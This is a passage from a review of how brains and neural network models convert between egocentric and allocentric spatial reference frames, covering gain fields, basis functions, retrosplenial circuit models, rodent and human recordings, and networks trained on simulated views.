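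Some of the likeness also follows from the network's design. Its eye-position inputs vary linearly with gaze, so any weighted sum of them forms a tilted plane. The sigmoid can bend this plane but cannot give it a peak, so a hidden unit's overall activity must increase steadily in one direction of gaze even before training. For the same reason, the network did not produce the peaked gain fields that the experimenters found in 22% of neurons. The receptive fields are better evidence that training matters, because they were most irregular in the untrained network and training usually made them smoother. However, the researchers compared the shapes by eye and described the comparison as qualitative.

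The network shows that a small group of units with gain fields can support an accurate head-centred readout. The network is weaker evidence that area 7a computes head-centred location, since nobody had found neurons there that behaved like the output units. Andersen and Zipser suggest that such neurons may lie in another area, or that no single neuron encodes head-centred location and the result appears only in where the eye or finger points.

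### Learning the conversion from a reward signal

The brain is unlikely to learn by backpropagation, because backpropagation requires a detailed error signal to travel backwards through the connections to each hidden unit. To test whether the hidden units' properties depended on backpropagation, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan (1990), in *AR-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a*, trained a similar network with a single reward signal. The network had 64 retinal inputs and 32 eye-position inputs, and each hidden and output unit fired with a probability set by its inputs.

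After each trial, every unit received the same payoff R, from 1 for a perfect answer down to 0 for an answer more than 80° off. If x is 1 when the unit fired and 0 when it did not, p was its probability of firing, and y is the activity arriving through a connection, the weight of that connection changes by

Δw = ρ[R(x − p)y + λ(1 − R)(1 − x − p)y]

The first term makes the unit more likely to repeat what it just did, in proportion to the payoff, and the second makes it more likely to do the opposite when the payoff is low. With the typical settings ρ = 0.3 and λ = 0.01, a unit with a firing probability of 0.3 strengthens an active connection (y = 1) by 0.21 after a perfect answer and weakens it by only 0.0009 after the worst. A unit needs no information about the errors of other units. Its firing varies randomly from trial to trial, and over many trials the payoffs show which way to change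 the weights.

The network learned the task to any desired accuracy in about as many trials as with backpropagation, though its error curve was noisier. Its hidden units had similar planar gain fields and large receptive fields. The researchers could move the trained weights into a backpropagation network, or the reverse, with no appreciable loss of accuracy on the trained patterns. Their fuller 1991 paper, *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, concludes that a network can acquire these properties without backpropagation.

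This answers the objection to backpropagation but does not show how the networks' design affected the results, because both networks had the same layered structure and similar inputs. The reward must also reflect the size of the error in degrees. Mazzoni and colleagues suggest that an animal could get such a signal by reaching for an object and seeing how far it missed. They stress that their units are not literal models of neurons.

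### Why products make several frames available

Pouget and Sejnowski (1997), in *Spatial Transformations in the Parietal Cortex Using Basis Functions*, explain why multiplication is useful even though the equation h = r + e contains only a sum. A neuron with a head-centred receptive field must respond when r + e is close to a particular value, and adding a retinal signal to an eye signal cannot produce that response.

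A unit that responds only to objects straight ahead of the nose should fire when retinal position r and eye position e are both zero, and also when r is 40° and e is −40°. It should stay silent when r is zero and e is −40°, and when r is 40° and e is zero. If its input is a retinal term plus an eye term, the inputs in the two cases where it should fire have the same sum as the inputs in the two where it should not, so no threshold can separate them. A linear probe for the colour of a chess piece fails for the same reason when the network encodes only whether the piece belongs to the player to move and which colour is to move.

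Products of the two signals remove this obstacle. On a plot with r along one axis and e along the other, a head-centred receptive field is a diagonal band, where r + e is nearly constant, and a retinal receptive field is a band parallel to the e axis. Each product unit covers one region of the plot. A weighted sum of enough units can build either band, with negative weights cancelling activity outside it. Mathematicians use the term "basis functions" for a set of functions, such as the sines and cosines of Fourier analysis, whose weighted sums can approximate almost any other function.

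In a simulation with horizontal angles only, Pouget and Sejnowski multiplied each of 11 bell-shaped retinal fields by each of 11 sigmoid functions of eye position to make 121 units. They fitted two weighted sums of these units using 441 combinations of retinal and eye position. One sum reproduced a head-centred receptive field and the other a retinal one, each with an average error within 3%. Both sums used the same units with different weights, so one brain area could serve both reaching, which needs head-centred or body-centred locations, and eye movements, which can use retinal ones.

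Such a group has no single reference frame. A linear probe would recover both retinal and head-centred location, so its success would not be evidence for one frame over the other. Only the neurons that read from the group, or the behaviour they control, have a definite frame.

The number of units in a basis set grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 11 functions for each variable, horizontal retinal and eye position take 11² = 121 units. Adding the vertical directions raises the total to 11⁴ = 14,641, and adding the horizontal and vertical position of the head raises it to 11⁶, or about 1.8 million. The Zipser–Andersen network handled both horizontal and vertical directions with nine hidden units, but training had adapted them to one output, whereas a basis set can also be used for outputs chosen later. Pouget and Sejnowski suggest that, as a compromise, the brain uses several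 areas, each with a basis set for two or three frames.

How well real neurons fit this account depends on the shape of their gain fields. A bell-shaped function of r multiplied by a linear function of e is not enough for a basis set. Gain fields in area 7a look roughly planar, but they were measured at only nine gaze positions, too few to distinguish a plane from a gentle sigmoid. Pouget and Sejnowski fitted planes to 174 neurons and extended them beyond the tested range, assuming that the gain keeps falling in a straight line there. Many planes reached zero within 40° of straight ahead, where the gain would have to level off because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. In a further simulation, gains that levelled off only at zero worked as well as sigmoids.

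### Head direction and the retrosplenial circuit

Gain fields can also convert between body-centred and world-centred frames. Burgess (2025) recalls in *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* that he and Sue Becker borrowed the idea from Pouget and Sejnowski for a model of spatial memory, replacing eye position with head direction. The 2007 version by Byrne, Becker and Burgess placed the conversion in the retrosplenial cortex. Dhindsa, Drobinin and colleagues (2014) summarise that model in *Examining the role of the temporo-parietal network in memory*, describing the circuit as lying between egocentric representations in the parietal cortex and lasting allocentric ones in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. Bicanski and Burgess kept the basic mechanism in their 2018 model, described in *A neural-level model of spatial memory and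 imagery*.

In the 2018 model, conversion starts in a group of parietal neurons called the parietal window and ends in the allocentric boundary vector cells. Each parietal window neuron fires when a wall lies at a particular distance and egocentric bearing, so together these neurons form an outline of the walls in front of the agent. The retrosplenial circuit between the two populations has 20 sublayers, one for every 18° of heading, and each sublayer is a complete copy of the boundary vector cell population.

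The wiring of each sublayer has one rotation built in. The table gives the connections for four headings.

| Heading of the sublayer | Wall ahead activates | Wall on the right activates | Wall on the left activates |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | "wall to the north" | "wall to the east" | "wall to the west" |
| East | "wall to the east" | "wall to the south" | "wall to the north" |
| South | "wall to the south" | "wall to the west" | "wall to the east" |
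| West | "wall to the west" | "wall to the north" | "wall to the south" |

The parietal window sends the scene to all 20 sublayers, each of which can produce a copy rotated by a different angle. Head direction cells supply the gain that selects the right copy. When the agent faces south, they activate the sublayer for south. A wall on the agent's left then drives that sublayer's "wall to the east" cell, which drives the corresponding boundary vector cell. If the agent turns to face north, the same wall is on its right, and the sublayer for north drives the same boundary vector cell.

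This circuit does the rotation in the conversion formula but not the change of origin, because boundary vector cells still measure distance from the agent. The model gets the agent's location from memory instead. In a familiar room, each place has its own pattern of wall distances and directions, and the boundary vector cells activate the place cells that the model has learned to associate with that pattern.

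The connections also run in reverse, which is how the model explains imagination. Place cells for a remembered spot activate its boundary vector cells, and the sublayer for an imagined heading converts the activity of those cells into an egocentric view. The model keeps the two directions separate by reducing the connections in the unused direction to 5% of full strength.

An earlier version of the model reproduced an observation by Bisiach and Luzzatti, who asked two patients to imagine standing in Milan's cathedral square. The patients mostly named the buildings on their right, and when they imagined facing the opposite way, they named the buildings they had left out before. They evidently remembered the whole square but could not reliably produce the left side of an egocentric view. In the simulation Burgess describes, the model recalled the square from a spot near the cathedral, facing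 south. Damage to the right parietal part of the model removed activity for the left side of the imagined scene, while the allocentric map still supplied the buildings.

The models also predicted egocentric and heading-dependent boundary cells, most of which experimenters have since recorded. Burgess also notes that a circuit in flies that converts the direction of movement from an egocentric to an allocentric frame has the same diagonal pattern of connections as the model. This is good evidence that brains can use this kind of wiring, but it cannot confirm where the conversion happens in mammals.

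An agent also needs the reverse conversion to act. In *A Computational Model for Spatial Navigation Based on Reference Frames*, Oess, Krichmar and Röhrbein (2017) built a simulated navigator whose hippocampal module computes the world direction of a goal and whose retrosplenial module subtracts the current heading to find how far the agent must turn. The retrosplenial module also keeps a confidence level for each frame and uses these levels to choose between following the direct bearing, heading for landmarks and repeating a stored route. The model describes information flow and leaves out the neural wiring that would do the subtraction.

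### Rolls's case for learning over time

The boundary models assume that development sets up the 20 rotations correctly. Rolls objected in *Spatial coordinate transforms linking the allocentric hippocampal and egocentric parietal primate brain* (2020) that the models also skip the earlier stages of primate vision, which begin with positions on the retina. He added that they rely on boundary cells known from rodents, which nobody had shown in single-neuron recordings from primates. His main argument, which applies to gain fields in general, is that gain modulation is imprecise in practice, so errors accumulate when one conversion feeds the next.

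His remedy uses the fact that objects usually stay put while the eyes move. During a few seconds of looking around, a cup may land on many parts of the retina, but its position relative to a still head does not change. A neuron that retains a trace of its recent activity can therefore learn that these different combinations of retinal and eye position belong together. In the version that Rolls simulates, the change in a connection's weight is

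Δw = α × (trace up to the previous moment) × (current input)

where α is the learning rate. The trace is a running average of the neuron's own firing, typically with a weight of 0.8 on its previous value and 0.2 on the latest activity. The neurons in each layer also inhibit one another, so that only about eight of the 1,024 are strongly active at a time.

Rolls put three such layers in sequence. The first combines retinal position with eye position to get a head-centred direction. The second adds head direction to get a compass bearing, and the third uses the viewer's place to identify the location being viewed, wherever the viewer stands. In a test of the first layer, nine combinations of retinal and eye position corresponded to five head-centred positions. After training, all three combinations for the middle position activated the same neurons, and none of the other six did. Rolls reports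 that learning with the trace made the representations much more precise than gain modulation alone.

This is compatible with the accurate readout that Pouget and Sejnowski obtained. They simulated a single stage with noise-free, evenly spaced units and fitted the weights by comparing each output with the right answer. Rolls's neurons have no right answer to compare against and must learn from what stays constant over time. His simulation made this learning considerably easier. It presented all the combinations for one position together and reset the trace before moving to the next, whereas real eye movements bring new objects into view without such a signal. It also implemented gain modulation by shifting the whole pattern of activity by the eye angle, which already performs most of the conversion. The trace rule therefore sharpened an existing conversion, and the simulation does not show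 whether neurons could learn the shift itself in this way.

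## Egocentric and allocentric cells in animal brains

A circuit that converts between egocentric and allocentric frames needs neurons that work in each, and experimenters have recorded both kinds, mostly in rats. They found allocentric cells first, starting in 1971. Most reports of egocentric cells that represent walls, objects and goals date from 2018 or later.

### Cells with world-fixed axes

| Cell | Fires when | Where recorded |
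|---|---|---|
| Place cell | the animal is in one part of the room | hippocampus |
| Head-direction cell | the animal faces one world direction, wherever it is | several areas, including the anterior thalamus and retrosplenial cortex |
| Grid cell | the animal is at any of many points that form a triangular lattice | medial entorhinal cortex |
| Border cell | a wall in one world direction is right beside the animal | medial entorhinal cortex |
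| Boundary vector cell | a boundary lies at a set distance in a set world direction | subiculum, next to the hippocampus |
| Object-vector cell | an object lies at a set distance in a set world direction | medial entorhinal cortex |

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky discovered place cells in the rat hippocampus in 1971. Jeffery explains that O'Keefe considered them parts of a map because each cell keeps its preferred location when the animal turns, the lighting changes, or landmarks are removed. A cell that fires in the same place whichever way the animal faces can't be responding to one particular view. However, each map is specific to one environment. In a different room, some cells stop firing, others start, and the rest fire in a new arrangement. Researchers call this change remapping.

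Head-direction cells, which Taube and colleagues discovered, signal which way an animal's head is pointing relative to local landmarks. In an otherwise symmetrical arena, the position of a cue card sets the cells' preferred directions each time the animal enters. When experimenters rotate the card, the preferred directions rotate with it, and the angles between them stay the same. In an unfamiliar arena, the cells first keep their orientation from the previous one, then soon align with the card.

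Grid cells, which Hafting and colleagues reported in 2005, probably get their even spacing from path integration, but walls also influence them. When experimenters stretched a familiar box, the firing fields of grid cells and place cells moved in the same direction as the walls, but only about half as far. The result looks like a compromise between the distance the rat had run and the position of the walls.

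In an earlier stretching experiment, O'Keefe and Burgess saw that different place cells followed different walls. This led them and their colleagues to predict boundary vector cells and propose that each place cell adds up signals from several of them. Other researchers later recorded boundary vector cells in the subiculum and border cells in the medial entorhinal cortex.

Boundary vector cells respond to drops as well as walls. Stewart and colleagues let rats explore three square platforms joined into a long rectangle, then moved the platforms 10 centimetres apart, leaving gaps that the rats could cross. Nine boundary vector cells had fired along a single edge of the rectangle, and all nine also fired along the matching edges of the new gaps. In the cells recorded on a rat's first visit to the separated platforms, these extra firing fields appeared within the first minute. A drop looks and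 feels different from a wall, so the cells seem to respond to where the floor ends rather than to any one sensation.

According to *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* (Dickmann, Korte and colleagues, 2026), Høydal and colleagues discovered object-vector cells. An object-vector cell responds to any object at a particular distance and direction, and it responds immediately to new objects in a new room. Landmark-vector cells in the hippocampus are more selective, because their responses also depend on which object is there.

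These world-fixed codes can be tied to quite a small part of the world. Jeffery describes an experiment in which researchers moved a one-metre box around a larger room. Place fields moved with the box when it shifted by a few centimetres. After repeated moves of a metre or more, the cells began to use a different map in each position. One cell fired differently in the two positions when the box was black but not when it was white. Jeffery concludes that the brain holds a mosaic of partly overlapping maps, each tied to its own surroundings.

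### Egocentric cells for walls, room centres and objects

Three groups recorded egocentric cells in rats foraging for scattered food in square arenas about 1.2 metres wide, and a fourth group used a one-metre arena.

| Region | Rats | Neurons recorded | Egocentric cells | What they respond to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsomedial striatum (Hinman and colleagues) | 4 | 939 | 171 (18%) | walls |
| Retrosplenial cortex (Alexander and colleagues) | 7 | 555 | 134 (24%) | walls |
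| Retrosplenial cortex (van Wijngaarden and colleagues) | 8 | 5,415 | 190 (3.5%) | walls |
| Postrhinal cortex (LaChance and others, 2019) | 11 | 338 | 39% | centre of the arena |

The two retrosplenial figures differ sevenfold largely because the groups counted cells differently. Van Wijngaarden and colleagues tested a cell for a preferred bearing only if its map looked like a ring around the arena, which excluded another 476 cells that had directional tuning but no ring. Alexander and colleagues did not require a ring, and they accepted a cell if it passed their test with either head direction or movement direction. With head direction alone and no minimum running speed, their share falls from 24% to 17%.

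Egocentric boundary cells are common in areas connected with sensing and movement, and rare in the medial entorhinal cortex, which holds grid cells. Alexander and colleagues classified 39% of neurons as egocentric boundary cells in the dysgranular part of the retrosplenial cortex, which has strong links with sensory and motor areas, and 10% in the granular part, which is more closely linked to the hippocampus. The share was 21% in the posterior parietal cortex and 38% in a motor area, although the motor sample had only 56 neurons. In the medial entorhinal cortex, only 9 of 297 neurons met the criteria.

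Most of these cells encode bearing more clearly than distance. When Alexander and colleagues removed egocentric bearing from their statistical model, its predictions became significantly worse for 125 of the 134 cells, compared with only 75 when they removed distance.

Hinman and colleagues tested whether egocentric boundary cells in the striatum depended on the look of a particular wall or room. When they replaced three of the four black walls with patterned ones, 19 cells kept their preferred bearings and distances. Another 14 cells kept theirs when the rats entered a new arena in a new room. Place cells often remap after such a change, but egocentric boundary cells can keep their tuning because they encode where a wall is relative to the animal, whatever the room.

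The postrhinal cortex contains slightly different cells. In a 2019 experiment by LaChance and others, described in Neuroscience News' *Knowing where the center of a space is helps inform spatial awareness*, 39% of neurons followed the egocentric bearing of the arena's centre, 17% followed the rat's distance from the centre, and 38% followed its head direction. Many cells belonged to more than one group. The bearing cells kept working in the dark and with objects in the arena. When the experimenters rotated the arena, the preferred directions of the head-direction cells shifted, but the bearing cells kept their tuning.

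The walls of a square room determine where its centre is, and Gofman and colleagues, recording in the same region, described cells tuned to boundaries. *Distinct codes for environment structure and symmetry in postrhinal and retrosplenial cortices* compared the two regions in square and L-shaped arenas. Retrosplenial cells followed local features of the geometry, while postrhinal cells represented the boundary more globally. The apparent tuning to the centre may therefore reflect the room's overall shape.

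The lateral and medial entorhinal cortices are the two main routes into the hippocampus. The Kavli Neuroscience Discovery Institute's *Lateral Entorhinal Cortex encodes an egocentric perspective of objects in the environment* summarises a 2018 study in which Wang, Chen and colleagues found cells in the lateral entorhinal cortex tuned to the egocentric bearing of objects, boundaries and goals. The institute interprets this region as supplying the content of an experience, which the hippocampus then places on an allocentric map.

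Lesion evidence gives this some support. *Lateral entorhinal cortex lesions impair both egocentric and allocentric object–place associations* (Kuruvilla, Wilson and Ainge, 2020) found that rats with damage to the area had trouble remembering where objects belonged in either frame. If the lateral entorhinal cortex served only egocentric memory, the lesions should not have impaired performance on the allocentric task. The result is consistent with the area supplying an egocentric signal to an allocentric memory, but also with the area simply identifying the objects.

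### Silencing the entorhinal and retrosplenial cortex

Recordings alone do not show whether egocentric cells send information to the allocentric map or receive information from it. Van Wijngaarden, Babl and Ito tried to determine this for the retrosplenial cortex by switching off one brain area while recording from another.

They first tested what makes retrosplenial border cells fire. When they added a wall that reached into the middle of the arena, the cells' average firing rate beside it rose from 1.19 to 1.58 spikes per second. An object 10 centimetres across, which the rats could walk around or climb, had no such effect. The cells kept their tuning in the dark and after the experimenters trimmed the rats' whiskers. When the experimenters removed the outer walls, leaving only a drop at the edge, 17 of 25 cells still fired normally.

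For comparison, the team recorded from the part of the sensory cortex that handles whisker touch. Some neurons there also fired near walls, but they fired near the object too. The team took all this as evidence that retrosplenial cells do not simply detect walls by sight or touch. The experiments don't rule that out, because they removed only one sense at a time and the cells could have relied on the other.

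The silencing experiments used the earth mover's distance to measure how closely a cell's map matched a ring around the arena. This distance is the smallest amount of "moving" that turns one distribution into another, so a lower score means a closer match. A cell had to score below 0.191 to count as a border cell.

The first method used a virus to give neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex a receptor that suppresses their firing when a drug activates it. The drug might have affected the retrosplenial cortex through a third area, so two more experiments used light to silence the direct pathway. One targeted the ends of entorhinal axons inside the retrosplenial cortex, and the other targeted the entorhinal neurons that send axons there.

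| What the experimenters silenced | Retrosplenial border cells | Score before | Score during |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medial entorhinal cortex, with a drug | 102 | 0.181 | 0.186 |
| Entorhinal axons in the retrosplenial cortex, with light | 34 | 0.187 | 0.203 |
| Entorhinal neurons that project there, with light | 141 | 0.184 | 0.192 |
| Nothing (light without the light-sensitive protein) | 33 | 0.173 | 0.176 |

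The match to the ring became significantly worse in all three silencing experiments and did not change significantly in the control. Some cells began to fire in the middle of the arena under the light. Other retrosplenial cells with stable preferred locations also became less precise, while head-direction cells kept their preferred directions.

The reverse experiment, suppressing the retrosplenial cortex, had no detectable effect on 83 border cells in the medial entorhinal cortex. These cells were scored on a different scale, designed for cells that fire along a single wall, and their average score did not change. Their firing rate changed little, from 1.33 to 1.27 spikes per second.

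The paper concludes that the conversion runs from allocentric to egocentric. It proposes that the entorhinal cortex encodes where the boundaries are in the room, head-direction cells encode the heading, and the retrosplenial cortex combines the two into an egocentric bearing. The survival of the head-direction cells fits this account, since their signal would arrive by a separate route.

The effect is small, though. After the drug, the average retrosplenial cell still scored well enough to count as a border cell, and in one of the light experiments it missed the cut-off by only 0.001. More importantly, the ring score ignores bearing, and most of the border cells in this study had no reliable preferred bearing. A blurred ring therefore shows that entorhinal input sharpens the signal for being near a wall, but it is much weaker evidence that the egocentric part of the signal comes from the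 entorhinal cortex.

The two areas also code different things, as the authors point out. A decoder using the activity of entorhinal border cells could estimate the rat's distance from the wall out to 50 centimetres, the middle of the arena, while one using retrosplenial cells could do so only to about 20 centimetres. Retrosplenial cells also mostly preferred walls on the opposite side of the body from their hemisphere, so each hemisphere would convert only about half of the surroundings.

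Retrosplenial border cells fired about 200 milliseconds before the rat turned. Cells in the right hemisphere, which tend to prefer walls on the left, fired before right turns, which take the animal away from such a wall. Entorhinal border cells showed no such lead. The retrosplenial cells may therefore help the rat use a map to guide its movement, or at least to avoid walls.

### Egocentric signals as input to the map

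The opposite view is that egocentric cells mainly carry information towards the hippocampus. Sensory information arrives in an egocentric frame, and Jeffery notes that several areas with egocentric boundary cells lie between the primary sensory cortex and the place cells. The postrhinal cortex is the best candidate for this role because it receives heavy visual input and projects strongly to the medial entorhinal cortex.

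The silencing study does not rule this out. Suppressing the retrosplenial cortex left the entorhinal border cells intact, but these cells could still get egocentric information from the postrhinal cortex. The suppression was also probably incomplete. In the matching entorhinal experiment, the drug significantly reduced firing in only 26 of 44 neurons near the injection, to about half their normal rate.

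Anatomy suggests that information flows from egocentric cells to the allocentric map in some brain areas and from the map to egocentric cells in others. Hinman and colleagues point out that the striatum receives input from the entorhinal and retrosplenial cortex but sends nothing directly back. Its egocentric cells are therefore unlikely to build the map directly, although it is still unknown whether they depend on it. The retrosplenial cortex has connections in both directions, so information may flow both ways there.

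Recordings from 2025 make a simple version of the input view harder to defend. In the cue-card experiment by LaChance and colleagues, directional tuning in the postrhinal cortex followed the card, as did the points in the arena to which many egocentric cells there were tuned. But grid cells, border cells and head-direction cells in and beside the medial entorhinal cortex all stayed aligned with the room.

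The team recorded the postrhinal neurons first, as they lowered the electrodes, so the entorhinal neurons came from rats with more practice. But days of training did not explain the difference, and the responses changed abruptly at the border between the areas. The entorhinal map did not turn with the card, as it should have if it simply converted postrhinal input at each moment. The rats always entered from the same wall, facing north, so they could have kept track of the room by their own movements. Visual egocentric input may set or correct the map without controlling it continuously.

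The team also looked for cells that favoured the goal, the unmarked spot where the rats earned food. Neither region represented the goal more strongly than other places, even though the rats spent much more time there than in equivalent squares elsewhere. Some postrhinal cells combined head direction with an egocentric bearing to a reference point, but these points were scattered and did not cluster at the goal.

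### Mixed codes in the hippocampus

The hippocampus, known for its allocentric place cells, also carries a good deal of egocentric information. In bats, Sarel and colleagues found hippocampal neurons tuned to the egocentric direction of a goal. The 2026 recordings from bats living in a group, described earlier, included both egocentric and allocentric neurons. These neurons encoded the locations of other bats, which move, so the recordings do not show how the same neurons would encode a fixed wall.

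The presence of place cells in an animal's brain is also poor evidence of which reference frame it uses to make choices. Gobbo and colleagues found place cells even in the rats that had learned an egocentric rule and could follow it without CA1.

Some neurons outside the hippocampus combine the two frames in a way that could directly support conversion between them. Wilber's *Interaction of egocentric and world-centered reference frames* describes recordings from the parietal cortex of rats that ran to a random sequence of lights around a circular platform. Some neurons responded to a particular combination of the light's egocentric position and the rat's head direction, and their activity anticipated the turn towards the goal. The gain-field models require this kind of combination at the intermediate stage.

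### Evidence in people

Researchers have also recorded place cells in people. Dickmann and colleagues list a human counterpart to the egocentric cells of rats. Kunz and colleagues found neurons that fire when a reference point in the surroundings lies at a particular bearing from the person, and the firing of some of these neurons also depends on the distance to that point.

Most human evidence comes from brain imaging, which measures the combined activity of many neurons. *A Goal Direction Signal in the Human Entorhinal/Subicular Region* found that activity patterns in that region encoded a goal's allocentric direction, while patterns in the precuneus, part of the parietal cortex, encoded its egocentric direction. People with a stronger direction signal in the entorhinal region were more accurate at the task.

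In earlier work on goal direction, the goals stood in front of the boundaries, so a signal for "goal to the north" could have been a signal for "wall to the north". Shine, Valdés-Herrera and colleagues (2019) separated the two in *Evidence for allocentric boundary and goal direction information*. Twenty-eight people learned a virtual environment with four distinct boundaries, then judged the world direction of objects in the scanner. The researchers used a classifier to try to distinguish north, south, east and west from the activity patterns.

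| Region | Direction of the boundary | Direction of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior entorhinal cortex | yes | no |
| Anterior entorhinal cortex | yes | yes |
| Posterior subiculum | yes | no |
| Anterior subiculum | no | yes |

The posterior entorhinal cortex corresponds to the medial entorhinal cortex of rats, so its allocentric boundary signal was expected. The anterior part corresponds to the lateral entorhinal cortex, where rats have egocentric cells. In people, however, the anterior part represented the world direction of both boundaries and goals, and the researchers found no egocentric signal there. The division between an allocentric medial entorhinal cortex and an egocentric lateral one may not hold in people. The task may also have favoured allocentric signals, because participants had to give world directions.

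Regions that seem allocentric can turn out to be egocentric under a stricter test, as *Disentangling reference frames in the neural compass* found for the parietal and retrosplenial cortex.

### Whether any code is truly allocentric

Some researchers doubt that the brain has allocentric codes at all, and think that combinations of egocentric codes may serve the same purpose. Filimon argued this from behaviour and language. The best evidence from neurons is the postrhinal recordings of 2019, in which experimenters could work out where the rat was in the room from the activity of cells that did not mark places.

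The calculation is short. Let d be the distance to the centre of the room, β the centre's egocentric bearing, positive to the left, and θ the heading measured anticlockwise from east. If the centre is at c, the rat is at

p = c − d(cos(θ + β), sin(θ + β))

If a rat faces north and the centre is 40 centimetres to its left, θ = 90° and β = 90°. The centre is due west of the rat, so the rat is 40 centimetres east of the centre. The brain could use this position without having any place cells, so an experimenter who decoded the position would be wrong to infer that the brain contains a map.

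But the formula contains θ, a direction in the world, so the egocentric account must also explain head direction. It can partly do so in the postrhinal cortex. With identical cards on opposite walls, many direction-tuned neurons there fired at two opposite headings, as they would if they were responding to a card's position relative to the rat.

The strongest opposing evidence comes from the same rats. Head-direction cells in and beside the medial entorhinal cortex kept a single preferred direction when two cards were present, and grid cells kept firing in the same places when the only card was moved. Any code built from the rat's current view of the card should have changed.

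The rat probably kept its bearings by adding up its own turns and steps, which are egocentric signals, but the heading it computed from them is allocentric. The sum of all turns since the rat entered gives its heading relative to a fixed starting direction, so a cell that encodes this sum has a preferred direction that stays fixed in the room.

The case for allocentric axes is therefore good, even if every allocentric signal is built from egocentric ones. There is a weaker case for a map that leaves out the observer, because place, grid and head-direction cells encode the animal's own position or heading, and border, boundary vector and object-vector cells encode where boundaries or objects are relative to the animal. None of these cells meets Filimon's stricter definition, which requires a code for where one object lies relative to another.

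The spatial view cells that Rolls and colleagues recorded in monkeys come closest to representing a location separately. According to Dickmann and colleagues, these cells fire when the monkey looks at a particular location, wherever the monkey is standing. They still depend on where the monkey is looking.

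## Networks that learn spatial codes from simulated views

Recordings from adult animals show which spatial codes a brain contains, but not which experiences or learning rules produce them. Simulations can help because researchers choose the images a network receives and the task it learns. In the simplest cases, the network only has to group, reconstruct, predict or recognise views, and gets no reward for reaching a place. The views are egocentric, since everything in the image shifts when the virtual animal turns. A code that stays the same during the turn must come from learning, the network's design or some extra input, and it isn't always obvious which.

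### How different views of one place come to share a code

Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, started from the fact that as a rat moves, single pixels in its view change quickly while its position changes slowly. They trained a network on images from a virtual rat with a 320° field of view in a textured room. The network had no memory and received no signal about the rat's own movement. It learned functions of the image whose output changed as slowly as possible.

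Suppose the rat stands by a window and turns around on the spot. Each view overlaps with the next, so a slowly changing output must be nearly the same for both. By the end of the turn, these overlaps have linked all the views from that spot, including pairs that look quite different. The output can then change gradually as the rat walks to the far end of the room. A unit with this output responds when the rat is near the window, whichever way it faces, so its code is fixed to the world.

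An output that never changed would be the slowest of all, but useless. To exclude it, the method gives each output y an average of zero and a variance of one, and requires different outputs to be uncorrelated. Within those limits it minimises

Δ(y) = average over time of (dy/dt)²

Whether position or heading is the slower signal depends on how the rat moves. Suppose the rat walks back and forth at speed v between two walls a distance L apart, while its head turns steadily at ω radians per second. If x is its distance from one wall and θ is its heading, the signals √2 cos(πx/L) and √2 cos θ each have a variance of one, and their Δ values are (πv/L)² and ω². In a two-metre room, at 20 centimetres per second, πv/L is about 0.31 radians, or 18°, per second. Position is the slower signal if the head turns faster than that, and heading is slower if the head turns more slowly.

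The simulations behaved the same way. When the rat turned quickly relative to its walking speed, the network developed units like place cells. When it turned slowly, the units were like head-direction cells. When it kept its gaze on one part of the wall while moving around, they resembled the spatial view cells of monkeys. Only the movement pattern differed between these cases. *Bio-inspired visual self-localization in real world scenarios using Slow Feature Analysis* concludes that a system must turn a lot while learning its surroundings if its position code is not to depend on heading.

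### The scene-perception network and its allocentricity score

A researcher can also tell the network which views belong together. *Probing neural representations of scene perception in a hippocampally dependent task* (Frey, Doeller and Barry, 2023) adapts the Four Mountains Test, which clinicians use to predict early Alzheimer's disease. The patient sees a picture of four mountains and, two seconds later, has to find the same landscape, shown from a new viewpoint, among four pictures. The other three pictures show the mountains in other arrangements. In the adapted version, one to four round objects stand on a floor, and half of the variants have a distant mountain range as a landmark.

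The images first pass through a convolutional network that has already learned to recognise objects. Its activations feed a series of layers named after brain areas, which lead through the perirhinal, parahippocampal and entorhinal cortex to CA3 and CA1 in the hippocampus. Training uses three images at a time: a first view a, another view p of the same scene, and a view n of a different scene. The network adjusts its weights to reduce

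loss = Σ max(|aᵢ − pᵢ| − |aᵢ − nᵢ| + α, 0)

where the sum runs over the units i of the CA1 layer and α is a margin. Take a margin of 0.2 and a unit that responds to a red object on the left of the image. If the object is on the left in a and n but on the right in p, the unit's activations might be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, which adds 1.0 to the loss. A unit that responds when the red object is near the mountains might have activations of 0.9 for a, 0.8 for p and 0.1 for n, which adds nothing. Training therefore favours the second kind of unit.

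To test a layer, the researchers took three images, two of them from the same scene, and checked whether the layer's activity was most similar for those two. Accuracy was 39% for the last layer of the recognition network, 89% for CA3 and 88% for CA1, compared with 33% for guessing.

They also gave each layer an allocentricity score, based on the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of a unit's activation across images of one scene. A unit with activations of 8, 10 and 12 for three views has a coefficient of 0.16, and one with 0, 10 and 20 has a coefficient of 0.82. The first unit is less sensitive to viewpoint, and the paper gives such units a high score, so the calculation must include another step that reverses the order. The average scores were −5.5 for the parahippocampal layer, −2.6 for the perirhinal layer, 5.0 for CA3 and 3.5 for CA1. These scores can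 rank the layers, but their size is hard to interpret without the missing step.

The ranking measures only insensitivity to viewpoint. A unit that responds to any scene with a red object would score well but carry no information about where the object is. The researchers therefore fitted linear probes for each object's position in both screen and world coordinates. Screen position became much harder to read after the medial entorhinal layer, while world position was effectively readable only from CA3. CA1 separated the scenes about as well as CA3, so a layer can recognise a scene from a new angle even when a linear probe cannot read the objects' world coordinates from it.

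Some individual CA1 units responded when an object was near the boundary or in a particular part of the floor, regardless of where the camera was. Frey and colleagues compare them to boundary and place cells, but these units respond to an object's position, whereas a place cell responds to the animal's own. They come closer to Filimon's strict definition of allocentric than the brain's place, grid and border cells do, although the paper shows only a few examples and the units' preferred locations changed from scene to scene.

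The network's design also helped it considerably in forming a world-fixed code. An extra training signal taught a retrosplenial layer to output the viewing direction, which is needed to rotate a view into world axes. CA3 combines several views of the same scene through self-attention, which mixes information between them, and this alone would make its activity for those views more similar. The results show that this architecture can learn a world-fixed code, but they are weaker evidence that such a code emerges from images and the triplet task alone.

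### Egocentric boundary codes from simulated rat vision

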